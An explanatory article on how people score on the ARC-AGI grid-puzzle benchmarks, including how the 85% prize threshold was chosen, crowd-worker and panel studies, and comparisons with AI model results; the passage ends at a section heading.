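# Human performance on ARC-AGI and the 85% prize threshold

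## The ARC-AGI test and its 85% prize threshold

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI) is a collection of grid puzzles that test whether a person or a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019. He meant the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for computers. The winning program of a 2020 competition solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, and the record in early 2024 was still only 34%. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, then head of AI at the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, an annual contest with more than a million dollars in prizes. To win the grand prize, a program had to score 85%.

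The organisers first presented 85% as the average human score. They withdrew that claim a day later but kept 85% as the prize threshold, so it is unclear how the threshold relates to human performance, if at all.

Part of the difficulty is that people's results can be turned into a single percentage in more than one way. Average accuracy is the share of people who solve a task, averaged over all the tasks in a set. Solvability is the share of tasks that at least a stated number of people solved, however many others failed. If half the people who try each task in a set solve it, average accuracy is 50% and solvability is 100%. A target of 85% on that set would be far above the typical person's score but well below what people can solve between them.

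### Puzzles, task sets and scoring

Each puzzle, or task, usually starts with two to five pairs of grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule, apply it to one or more new inputs and draw the outputs. A test input and its correct output form a test pair. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that the tasks require only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, with no need for language or factual knowledge.

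They give "objects fall down" as the kind of rule that was common in the first version. In a task built on this rule, the first example might show a single blue cell in the top row of a five-by-five black grid, with an output where the cell is in the bottom row of the same column. The second example has two red cells at different heights, and both end up in the bottom row. The test input has a green bar, two cells wide, in the middle of the grid, and the correct output has the bar on the bottom row in the same two columns. The rule "move everything down four rows" would fit the first example but not the second, which is why a task needs several examples.

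An answer counts only if every cell is right, so a grid with the green bar one column too far to the left scores zero, as a blank grid would. Chollet's original 2019 procedure allowed three attempts at each test input. Under the prize competition's 2026 rules, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a program submits two answers for each test input and gets credit if either is right. An extra attempt can raise a score but never lower it, so a human result with three attempts is not directly comparable with a machine result with two.

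The rules are unclear about how tasks with several test inputs are scored, but the published scores suggest that such tasks can earn partial credit. The best competition score of 2025, 24.03%, is equivalent to about 28 and five-sixths tasks out of 120.

The tasks come in four sets, two public and two hidden. Chollet and his co-authors give the set sizes for the first version, ARC-AGI-1. *Navigating ARC-AGI*, an independent guide for newcomers, gives them for ARC-AGI-2, its harder 2025 successor.

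| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | about 1,000 | practice and development |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | developers' own testing |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | testing commercial models |
| Private | 100 | 120 | final scores in the prize competition |

The semi-private set dates from mid-2024. Commercial models run on their makers' servers, so testing one means sending the tasks over the internet, and the organisers don't use the private set for these tests.

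In ARC-AGI-1, the training tasks are the easiest, the public evaluation tasks are harder, and the private tasks seem to be harder still, according to Chollet and colleagues. They consider this unevenness a flaw, and for ARC-AGI-2 they matched the three evaluation sets on human accuracy. A percentage score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore means little unless the reader knows which set it came from. The prize threshold applied to the private set.

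### How the organisers chose 85%

When the contest opened on 11 June 2024, its public messages equated the 85% target with average human performance on the public evaluation set. A reader named Max pointed out that this was wrong, and the next day ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged the mistake and corrected the website. The published research had tested people only on the public training set, which is easier. The mistake almost certainly came from the 83.8% average that a New York University team had measured on forty training tasks in 2021.

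According to the update, the organisers debated the target, considered goals as high as 95–100%, and regarded the final choice of 85% as "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it based on "the existing public literature" and because it was high enough to count as solving the benchmark but low enough to allow for the benchmark's imperfections.

The appeal to the literature is weak, given the admission just before it in the same update. The average of 83.8% on training tasks may explain where a number in the mid-eighties came from. But the private set is two steps up in difficulty, so that average is not evidence that an average person would score 85% on it. If anything, it suggests that the average person would score lower.

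The argument for allowing for imperfections does not depend on how average people perform. Some tasks might be ambiguous or contain errors, and even a perfect solver would then lose points. On a set of 100 tasks, a threshold of 85% allows fifteen failures. But ARC Prize also stated that humans can solve 100% of the tasks, since people had verified them all by hand. If that is right, few tasks can have been broken, and the 95–100% goal that the organisers considered and rejected looks more natural. They did not explain why they chose a margin of fifteen points rather than five.

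Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long followed the benchmark, asked why the threshold was 85% in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). "Actually, I'm not sure," she wrote. She saw that the number was related to the New York University result, and she quoted the organisers' line about a benchmark that was solved but imperfect. She also warned that the university's figure probably overestimated how well people would do on the harder sets. Chollet had proposed that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without training, but as far as Mitchell knew, nobody had tested this.

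The 85% threshold the organisers chose in 2024 was close to one known human average. They applied it to tasks on which no one had measured average human performance, and they defended it mainly as a sensible point at which to declare the benchmark beaten.

### From o3 to the 2026 competition

No entrant came near the target in the first year. MindsAI had the best score on the private set, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. The best eligible team, the ARChitects, reached 53.5%.

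Shortly after that contest closed, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored much higher on the semi-private test of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report 76% with an estimated $200 of computing per task and 88% with an estimated $20,000 per task. The result was not eligible for the prize because competition entries had to run offline, on limited hardware, with open code. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

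The same paper describes the preview as the first system to surpass "the nominal human baseline", but gives no figure for that baseline. Only the $20,000 run cleared 85%, by three tasks in a hundred, though the cheaper run may also have surpassed the baseline if the phrase refers to a lower average for ordinary people. Six months before o3 was tested, the organisers had rejected the idea that 85% was average human performance, but their wording still allowed that reading.

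ARC-AGI-2 replaced the first version in the competition on 26 March 2025. Released models that had scored around 50% on the old tasks scored about 3% on the new ones. ARC Prize kept the threshold at 85%, offering $700,000 for reaching it on the new private set, now with a cost limit of roughly $2.50 per task. It gave no reason for the percentage in its published 2025 rules.

The new set of tasks gave the organisers a chance to recalculate the threshold from human results, which this time they were collecting themselves. They tested members of the public in three sessions between November 2024 and May 2025, and used the data to discard tasks that too few people had solved and to balance the sets against one another. The 85% figure cannot have come from the complete results, because the contest had opened with it in the rules about two months before testing ended. The organisers kept 85% in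 the 2026 rules, after they had those results, again without giving a derivation. The figure appears to have carried over from ARC-AGI-1.

The 2025 contest ended with the grand prize unclaimed. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03%. The contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), counts 1,455 teams and puts the cost of NVARC's entry at $0.20 per task. Commercial systems, which were free of the contest's limits, were well ahead by then. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system that the start-up Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54%. Later in December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the public evaluation set with an OpenAI model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) called this well beyond human level, although it was ten points short of the 85% prize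 threshold.

In 2026 the threshold lost its hold on the grand prize. This was to be the last official contest on ARC-AGI-2, and a pre-launch draft of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page promised the grand prize to the top score, whatever it turned out to be, with a separate $200,000 bonus for reaching 85%. The official rules changed this again. They split the money three ways:

- $275,000 in progress prizes, spread over eight places
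- a $275,000 grand prize for the best written account of a solution, which judges marked on six criteria
- a $150,000 bonus for the first eligible program to score at least 85% on the private set

The rules still named 85% as the objective, but reaching it was now neither necessary nor sufficient to win the grand prize.

Four teams scored above 85% on the private set, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the announcement of the results, which ARC Prize had scheduled for 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Entries had to run without internet access, so they could not make live calls to a commercial model. A year earlier, the winner had solved less than a quarter of the tasks.

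Press accounts of the prize money do not quite match the published rules. Faisal writes that a score of 85% unlocked the grand prize and that the four teams shared the $150,000 bonus, which the rules had promised to the first team alone. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the grand prize. If the organisers kept to their rules, Chen won it for the written account, not the score. Both reports give Chen's score as 91.25%.

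### Leading models in November 2026

Commercial models had passed 85% on both versions months before the contest ended. The organisers' leaderboard tests them on the semi-private sets, without the contest's limits on hardware and internet access. ARC Prize's *Results* table has six entries for November 2026:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% |
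| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 84.5% | 49.3% |

Comparing these scores with human ones requires caution, because the people who took the ARC-AGI-2 tests needed no prior training, whereas the models were probably trained on a good deal of ARC material. In its 2025 review, ARC Prize reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of digits with no mention of ARC or colours, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. The organisers concluded that public ARC data was well represented in the model, and believed this was helping models on both versions of the benchmark, though they could not tell by how much.

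The ARC-AGI-1 column also bears on the 2024 choice of an 85% threshold. Four of the six models scored exactly 98.5%, as did six others that ARC Prize lists for June to October. On a set of 100 tasks, that is a loss of one and a half tasks. So many identical scores suggest a ceiling, perhaps because one or two tasks are faulty or ambiguous. These scores are from the semi-private set, which may differ somewhat from the private set to which the threshold applied. But if flawed tasks were about as rare in both, the imperfections that the organisers wanted to allow for would have lowered a strong solver's score by a point or two, far less than the 15 points they allowed.

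## How crowd workers scored in the two New York University studies

The New York University study *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reported an average of 83.8% for 95 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short paid online jobs. Each earned $7.50, plus a possible $1 bonus.

The researchers drew forty tasks at random from those in the public training set that had a single test input and a correct output no larger than 15 by 15 cells. Each person got ten of the forty, so on average between 23 and 24 people tried each task. Participants built their answers in an on-screen editor and had three attempts at each task, as in Chollet's 2019 procedure. After each attempt, they learned whether it was right, but not what was wrong with it.

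Johnson and colleagues report an average accuracy of 83.8% within three attempts. Their abstract gives the average per participant as 80%, but in the results section the average participant solved 8.38 out of ten tasks, so the 80% appears to be loosely rounded. The success rate was 80% or higher on 26 of the 40 tasks and 38.1% on the hardest.

Because of the limits on grid size and test inputs, the forty tasks represented neither the whole training set nor the harder evaluation set. The program that won the 2020 competition solved 57.5% of the forty tasks but only 21% of the competition's hidden ones, which gives a rough idea of how easy the selection was for a machine. Part of the gap may exist because the program's developers could practise on the public training tasks.

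### H-ARC: all 800 public tasks

A team at the same university later tested people on every public task in ARC-AGI-1. *H-ARC* (short for Human-ARC), by LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), reports results from 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers, 783 on the training set and 946 on the evaluation set. Most people received five tasks, chosen at random from one set. The first 241 people in the training group received ten, but the researchers then halved the number to keep participants from leaving early. On average, 11.8 people tried each training task and 10.3 tried each evaluation task.

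Before starting, participants watched instructions, solved an easy practice task and passed a quiz, which they could retake as often as needed. They then had three attempts at each task, with no time limit on any one task, and learned after each attempt whether it was right. The researchers used only the first test pair of each task, so the scores are slightly too high for the tasks, about one in twenty, that have more than one pair.

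Participants received $10 regardless of their results, for a session that averaged 29 minutes in the evaluation group. The researchers afterwards picked one task at random and paid participants another $1 if they had solved it and adequately described its rule in writing.

LeGris and colleagues reported average accuracy after one, two and three attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Training set | Evaluation set |
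|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

The paper's headline figures are averages after three attempts: 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. The two-attempt average on the evaluation set, 60.2%, is a better comparison for prize entries, which also get two attempts. On that set, roughly a quarter of the people who got the first answer wrong got the second right, and a tenth of those who were still wrong succeeded on the third.

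Even at two attempts, the H-ARC test conditions don't exactly match the prize rules. Participants knew their first answer was wrong before they gave a second, whereas a program has to submit both without feedback. The program can partly make up for this by preparing its second answer on the assumption that the first is wrong, but being told of an error may prompt a person to take a second look they otherwise wouldn't.

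On the training set, people scored 7.6 points lower than in the 2021 study under nearly the same rules. The most likely reason is that the forty tasks used in 2021 were easier than the training set as a whole. The limit on grid size can explain only a little of the difference, because LeGris and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between output size and success on training tasks, and none on evaluation tasks. They were not certain why the evaluation set is harder, but people spent longer thinking about its tasks, and the researchers suspect that its rules are harder to find or carry out. People had particular trouble with rules that superimpose two parts of a grid and combine them with logical operations.

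The journal version, *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025), presents H-ARC as a resource for other researchers and gives no accuracy figures in its abstract. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues still use the 2024 averages in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), where they give 59.9% as the human average for a single attempt at training tasks.

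### People who left early

About a quarter of the evaluation group (242 of 946 people) left before finishing their tasks, compared with 90 of 783 in the training group. Because of these dropouts, 13.3% of the expected evaluation results are missing. If people tended to leave when a task looked too hard, the observed average is too high. The higher dropout rate on the harder set suggests they did, but most gave no reason, and some may have run out of time or had technical trouble.

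LeGris and colleagues put limits on the possible error by filling in the missing results. For someone who had finished three of five tasks, the researchers drew two more tasks at random and counted both as failures. They did this for everyone who had left early, recalculated the average, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times with new draws. The result was 55.9%, or 68.9% when they counted the missing tasks as solved instead.

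A quick calculation gives nearly the same limits. If 13.3% of the results are missing and the rest average 64.2%, counting every missing result as a failure gives 0.867 × 64.2%, or 55.7%. Counting them all as successes adds 13.3 points, for 69.0%.

With two attempts, the average crowd worker's score would be 52.4% if everyone who left had failed every remaining task, and 65.4% if they had solved them all. The researchers regard both extremes as somewhat unrealistic. Even the higher figure is about twenty points below the 85% prize threshold.

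### How much individuals differed

The 64.2% average in H-ARC seems to reflect a mixture of people who solve nearly every task and people who solve very few, rather than a crowd in which everyone solves about two in three. On the evaluation set, 33.8% of participants solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had had the same 64.2% chance of solving each of five tasks, only about 11% would have solved all five, and fewer than 1% would have solved none.

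People who left early inflate the numbers at both extremes. For example, someone who failed one task and quit counts among those who solved none. But a great many people would have had to leave early to produce figures so far from those expected if everyone had equal ability. Some participants were much better at the tasks than others, or tried much harder.

Five tasks are too few to treat the 33.8% as the share of people who would beat the 85% threshold. Four out of five is 80%, so only a perfect score exceeds 85%, and luck produces many perfect scores. A person who would solve 70% of all the evaluation tasks has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of solving five chosen at random. For a person who would solve exactly 85%, the chance is only 44%.

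The perfect scorers therefore include people whose true level is well below 85%, and some people above 85% will have missed a task. H-ARC pools thousands of results, so it can estimate the crowd's average score, but not what fraction of the crowd would reach the threshold.

### Low effort, low pay and misplaced cells

Participants in H-ARC had little financial reason to persist with a hard task. They received $10 whether or not their answers were right. A $1 bonus depended on only one of their five tasks, so solving any particular task was worth about 20 cents on average, and only if they also wrote a decent description. The average score might therefore understate what the same people could do if they tried harder.

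Some of the wrong answers do suggest that people gave up. In their 2026 paper, LeGris and colleagues found that 7.3% of the 5,156 wrong answers from the evaluation set were copies of the test input, sometimes with a cell or two changed. Another 3.8% were copies of an example grid, and 1.3% were the blank grid the editor starts with. Together these make up about one in eight wrong answers. The true share of half-hearted answers could be higher, since people who lose interest can also submit unfinished drawings.

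Other figures suggest that many people were trying. In the 2024 paper, participants spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on evaluation tasks, compared with 4 minutes 19 seconds on training tasks. If most people had been clicking through for the money, they probably wouldn't have spent longer on the harder set. Nearly three quarters of the wrong evaluation answers also had the correct height and width, which people usually had to set themselves.

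It is easier to put a limit on how many errors came from slips in the editor, where a person understands the rule but colours a cell wrongly. LeGris and colleagues counted an answer as a near miss if the grid had at least ten cells and no more than two of them were wrong. There were 251 near misses on the evaluation set, 4.9% of the wrong answers.

An average of 10.3 people tried each of the 400 evaluation tasks, which makes about 4,120 cases of one person trying one task. If all 251 near misses came from different cases, and none of those people went on to solve the task, counting the near misses as correct would raise average accuracy by about six points. The real effect must be smaller, because some people will have spotted the slip and corrected it on their next attempt. Even with the full six points added, and with the dropouts treated as favourably as possible, the two-attempt average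 is below 72%.

Many of the remaining errors seem to come from applying the wrong rule. The researchers began with a short program that solved the task and had a language model suggest small changes to it. They kept a changed program only if its output matched a participant's wrong answer to within two cells. They found such a program for 46.2% of the evaluation errors left after removing near misses, copies and blanks.

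In one training task, the correct rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer fits a simpler rule, that the rightmost shape becomes red. This rule works in the first two examples but fails in the third. About a fifth of the evaluation errors that the programs reproduced also fit a rule that worked for only some of the examples, more often the first ones than the last.

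LeGris and colleagues interpret such errors as satisficing, which means settling on an answer that seems good enough without looking for a better one. If they are right, low effort and wrong rules partly overlap as explanations, since a participant with more to gain might have checked the third example and started again. But the method leaves about half of the errors unexplained, and a program that reproduces a person's answer may not match what the person was thinking.

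Ambiguous tasks appear to account for very few failures. In the evaluation set, 1.6% of the reproduced errors came from a rule that fitted every example but gave a different answer from the official one.

None of these explanations brings the evaluation average close to 85%, but the H-ARC data are not enough to determine how much effort affected it. The 2024 paper defines the average as what a Mechanical Turk worker "will typically do at the given pay rate", and acknowledges that bonuses for correct answers, more time pressure or a broader sample could change it. The researchers put more weight on whether anyone at all could solve a task than on the average.

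### The Boston University studies

Research at Boston University gives some idea of how much the choice of people and working conditions can matter. It used CogARC, a set of 75 tasks hand-picked from the ARC-AGI-1 training set to cover a range of rules and difficulty. The researchers took only tasks whose input and output grids are the same size, which removes a common source of error. In H-ARC, nearly a third of the wrong answers on training tasks had the wrong height or width.

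*What common error patterns can tell us about human problem solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2024) reports that 233 Mechanical Turk workers averaged 78.9% on these tasks, with three attempts at each. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 80.1% for what appears to be the same group, minus 13 people who had solved ten tasks or fewer.

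The closest H-ARC figure is the three-attempt average on the training set, 76.2%. CogARC's is only a few points higher, although several conditions favoured it. CogARC's workers were all between 18 and 35, while those in H-ARC ranged from 18 to 77. CogARC's workers also received $5 plus 10 to 20 cents for every task they solved. The researchers calculated accuracy from the tasks each person completed, and not everyone finished all 75 in the two hours allowed.

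Most people completed dozens of tasks, so individual scores are more informative here than in H-ARC. They ranged from 13.7% to 100%, with a median of 83.6%. At most half of these workers therefore scored above 85%, even on training tasks, with three attempts and the weakest participants removed. As the session went on, people started drawing sooner but their results became slightly worse, which suggests that having only five tasks did little to lower H-ARC participants' scores.

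In a smaller experiment in the 2026 paper, Ahn and colleagues recruited 40 other adults through a university job board, paid them $30 each and supervised them over a video call. These participants averaged 89.5% on the same 75 tasks, more than nine percentage points above the crowd workers. The two groups differed in recruitment, pay and supervision. The supervised group could also see the examples while they drew, whereas the crowd workers had to switch between two views. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

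This is the only group average above 85% in the New York and Boston studies. It comes from training tasks with three attempts, and neither university gave a supervised group the harder evaluation tasks.

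## Whether people can solve every ARC-AGI-1 task

Crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation set, yet ARC Prize has maintained that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-1. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Discussions of the benchmark often mix up three claims:

- A typical person can solve most of the tasks.
- Every task has at least one person who can solve it.
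- At least one person can solve nearly all of the tasks.

It could be true that someone can solve each task, that one person can solve nearly all of them, or that a typical person can solve most of them. Each can be true without the others. If ten people each solve a different tenth of a set, every task has a solver, but nobody scores above 10%. One person might also score 98% on tasks that most people fail.

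### What a typical person can solve

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, Chollet wrote that a typical human could solve most of the evaluation set without previous training, and that people seemed able to solve the majority of tasks on their first try. He gave no scores and said he hoped to collect enough human data to investigate further.

Five years later, the H-ARC study supplied such data, using his rule of three attempts per task. The 64% average fits his claim if "most" means more than half. The evidence for success on the first try is weaker. Crowd workers averaged 47.8% on evaluation tasks with one attempt, and LeGris and colleagues estimated a range of 41.6% to 54.6% after accounting for people who left early.

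Even if Chollet was right, his claim doesn't support a threshold of 85%, because it is also consistent with a person solving 55% of the tasks.

### Two people who solved nearly everything

The best evidence that one person can solve nearly all the tasks comes from the private set. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people attempted the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved all 100.

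The organisers have published very little about these two testers. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, notes that the technical report on the 2024 contest gave the same scores and no further information about either person. The post's author assumes they were not a representative sample. ARC Prize's leaderboard once listed the 98% under the label "Stem Grad", which suggests a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. It is unclear how the organisers found the testers, how much time and how many attempts they allowed them, or whether the testers had practised on the public tasks.

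A hundred tasks are enough to show that these two people were very good at the puzzles, but not how good everyone else is, because there were only two of them and how they were chosen is unknown. In H-ARC, a third of the evaluation group solved every task they tried and a sixth solved none. Two testers who were picked for their skill, or who volunteered because they liked puzzles, would probably get high scores whatever the average person could do.

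The combined 100% adds little information beyond the individual scores. One tester missed three tasks and the other missed two. If the misses were random, the chance that they had none in common would be about 94% (97/100 × 96/99). The result does show that none of the private tasks was impossible.

Chollet and colleagues generalise further, stating that highly intelligent people could solve more than 97% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks "without much effort". They present this as an empirical finding but cite no study, and judging by the number, they seem to have had the two testers in mind.

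In the same paper, Chollet and colleagues say one weakness of ARC-AGI-1 is that they had no official human baseline, measured under consistent conditions, for the hidden tasks that decided the competitions. Outside researchers had tested people on the public tasks, but with different participants, incentives, time limits and interfaces.

### Whether every task has a solver

In 2024, the organisers said that humans could solve every task, on the grounds that people had verified them all by hand. That could mean that someone solved each task without seeing the answer, or only that someone checked that the answer followed from the examples. In his 2019 paper, Chollet reported more specifically that each task had been solved by at least one of "three high-IQ humans", who did not communicate with each other, but he gave no individual scores.

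Three people would have to be very good to solve all 1,000 tasks in the original collection between them. If each failed a random tenth of the tasks, all three would fail about one task in 1,000. If each failed 36%, like the average H-ARC participant on the evaluation set, they would leave about 47 unsolved. But Chollet may have dropped any task that all three failed, in which case even weaker solvers would have solved all the remaining tasks between them.

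H-ARC is better evidence, because the researchers used the public tasks unchanged and assigned them to people at random. LeGris and colleagues found that 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person within three attempts. Five of the unsolved tasks were in the training set and five in the evaluation set. More than 90% of the tasks were solved by at least three people. Within two attempts, the number allowed in the prize competition, 97.8% of the evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person.

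Nearly every task can have at least one solver even when the average score is only 64%. If a share *p* of crowd workers would solve a particular task, a randomly chosen worker fails it with probability 1 − *p*, and ten such workers all fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Share who would solve the task | Chance that at least one of ten solves it | Chance that all ten fail |
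|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 65% | 35% |
| 5% | 40% | 60% |

If 80% of people would fail a task, there is an 89% chance that at least one person in a group of ten would solve it. Average scores can therefore vary widely even when nearly every task is solved by someone. If all the tasks were equally hard and people averaged 36% on them, about 98.8% of the tasks would be solved by at least one person in a group of ten, the same proportion as in H-ARC.

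Requiring three solvers is a stricter test. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least three of ten people solve it is only 32%. More than 90% of the public tasks passed this test, which is a better sign that few of them are very hard.

The same formula shows why the ten unsolved tasks may be solvable. If one worker in ten could solve a task, a group of ten would all fail it about a third of the time. Fourteen such tasks in the evaluation set would be enough to account for the five that went unsolved there. LeGris and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, and expect that more people or more attempts would have produced more solutions. With 100 people, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one would solve a task with a success rate of only 5%.

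The paper is less careful when it says that if you contact ten random people online, at least one will be able to solve any given task. This is true of nearly all the tasks, but ten people are often too few for the hardest ones. The study also tested people on only the first test pair of each task, so for the few tasks with several pairs, perhaps nobody solved the whole task.

*ARCANA* (2026) reports a similar gap on a newer benchmark of 200 analogy puzzles. People's average accuracy was 69%, but 96% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people. Both figures allow for typing errors.

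### Whether correct answers came from the intended rule

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the rule. A single-cell output, for example, has only ten possible answers, so three different guesses have a 30% chance of including the right one.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules behind people's and models' answers on ConceptARC. This benchmark is similar to ARC-AGI-1 but easier, with 480 test inputs built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The human data came from a 2023 study in which people recruited online saw each puzzle as a picture, drew the output and described their rule in words.

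People got 73% of the outputs right on the first attempt. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate of the three reasoning models in the main comparison, scored 77% when given the grids as arrays of numbers and at most 29% when given them as images.

The researchers then sorted the written rules by hand into those that matched the intended idea, those that fit the examples through some unintended pattern, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote a rule that sorts the least frequent colours by code number and outputs the second. This gave the right answer only because the middle colour happened to come second in that order.

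The table shows what lay behind the correct answers. The models in this comparison worked from numbers and could run Python code.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

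About 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 27% of o3's. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, since many of these rules were missing or unclear. The 2023 study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers, so there is no way to tell how often someone found the right idea but made a mistake drawing the answer.

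People also had no colour codes to exploit, because they saw pictures rather than numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from numbers, but nobody has tested this.

For ARC-AGI-1, the result makes it likely that most human successes in H-ARC were genuine. A task that several people solved almost certainly has a rule that people can find. This is a little less certain for a task with one success in ten, especially if its output is small.

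### Comparing a group of people with one machine

LeGris and colleagues distinguish competence, which is whether any human can in principle solve the tasks, from performance, which is how well particular people did under particular conditions, as measured by the 64% average. They expect a finding about competence to last longer than an average, because later results can't change the fact that someone has solved a task.

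The distinction helps in deciding whether a benchmark is fair. If people have solved nearly every task, a machine's failures can't be blamed on broken puzzles. But LeGris and colleagues also list the 98.8% as the "best" human score beside the scores of individual models, and suggest it as a goal for AI, as expert play once was in chess and Go. A chess champion is one player, whereas nobody in H-ARC scored 98.8% on the evaluation set, and most participants saw only five of its 400 tasks.

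The group also had far more chances than a program in the prize competition, which gets only two answers per task. Ten people with three attempts each can submit up to 30 answers, and the task counts as solved if any one of them is right. Ten people working together under the two-answer limit would have to decide which answers to submit, and they might choose the wrong ones.

Pooled human results are still used as a target for single systems. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) compared his program's 72.9% on the newer benchmark with a human panel's 100% and concluded that substantial room for improvement remained. The program did have room to improve, but the 100% meant that at least two people had solved each task, so the gap did not compare the program with any one person.

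Pooling improves machine results too. In the 2020 competition, the best program solved about a fifth of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries together solved 49%. Two runs of the same model can also solve different tasks. *PotARCin* (2026) used a stricter test, requiring models to pass five separate checks on each ARC-AGI-1 task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, with 146 in common. Together the two runs passed 227 tasks, about a fifth more than the better run alone.

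Beger and colleagues offer a more even comparison, because they pooled both people and models. At least one person gave a correct answer with the intended rule for 476 of the 480 ConceptARC inputs. Across its text-based runs, o3 found the intended rule for 412, and the three models together found it for 454. Pooling the models closed about two thirds of the gap between o3 and the human group. The researchers had no scores for individual participants, so they could not work out how many people it would take to match one model.

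ARC Prize has since separated the two questions for ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of interactive environments. The organisers still base their claim that people can solve every environment on the fact that at least two people beat each one. For scoring, however, they changed the human baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the change.

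The closest available comparison between individual people and individual models on ARC-AGI-1 is between the testers, who scored 97% and 98%, and several models that had reached 98.5% by November 2026. The testers were scored on the private set and the models on the semi-private set, so a difference of a point or so is too small to show which is better.

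## How the ARC-AGI-2 human panel was tested and scored

ARC Prize used its human tests both to choose the ARC-AGI-2 tasks and to report how well people do on them. Dropping the tasks that people failed raises the average on the rest, so the reported scores depend on which tasks were kept.

### The test sessions

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in three rounds, mostly at a venue in San Diego. Up to 34 people at a time worked independently at computers in a conference room. They filled in a short survey, went through a tutorial on the editor and then worked on randomly assigned tasks. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for every task they solved.

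The bonus gave people a much stronger incentive to solve tasks than the single $1 bonus in H-ARC. The panel solved 8,277 test pairs in 515 sessions, or about 16 per session. These would have earned about $80 per session if each pair had come from a different task, but some tasks had more than one pair, so the average bonus was a little lower.

Sessions outnumbered participants by 108, so some people attended more than once. When they returned, they had already had up to 90 minutes of practice on similar puzzles, a small exception to the organisers' claim that the tasks are solvable without prior training.

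Chollet and colleagues do not explain how they recruited participants. They found no clear, statistically significant link between performance and occupation, technical experience, programming, mathematics or self-rated skill at puzzles, and concluded that the tasks test general problem-solving rather than specialist knowledge. This also makes it less likely that an unusual mix of professions distorted the scores. Participants were still self-selected, since all of them had volunteered and about 30% of those who registered did not turn up.

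The candidate tasks were a mix of new ones and unused ones from earlier versions, with 1,848 test pairs in total. The panel made 13,405 attempts, about 7.3 per test pair, and 62% were successful. An attempt is any viewing longer than five seconds, so someone who looked at a test pair for six seconds and moved on counts as having failed it, and someone who gave up and came back later may count twice.

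### How a task got into the benchmark

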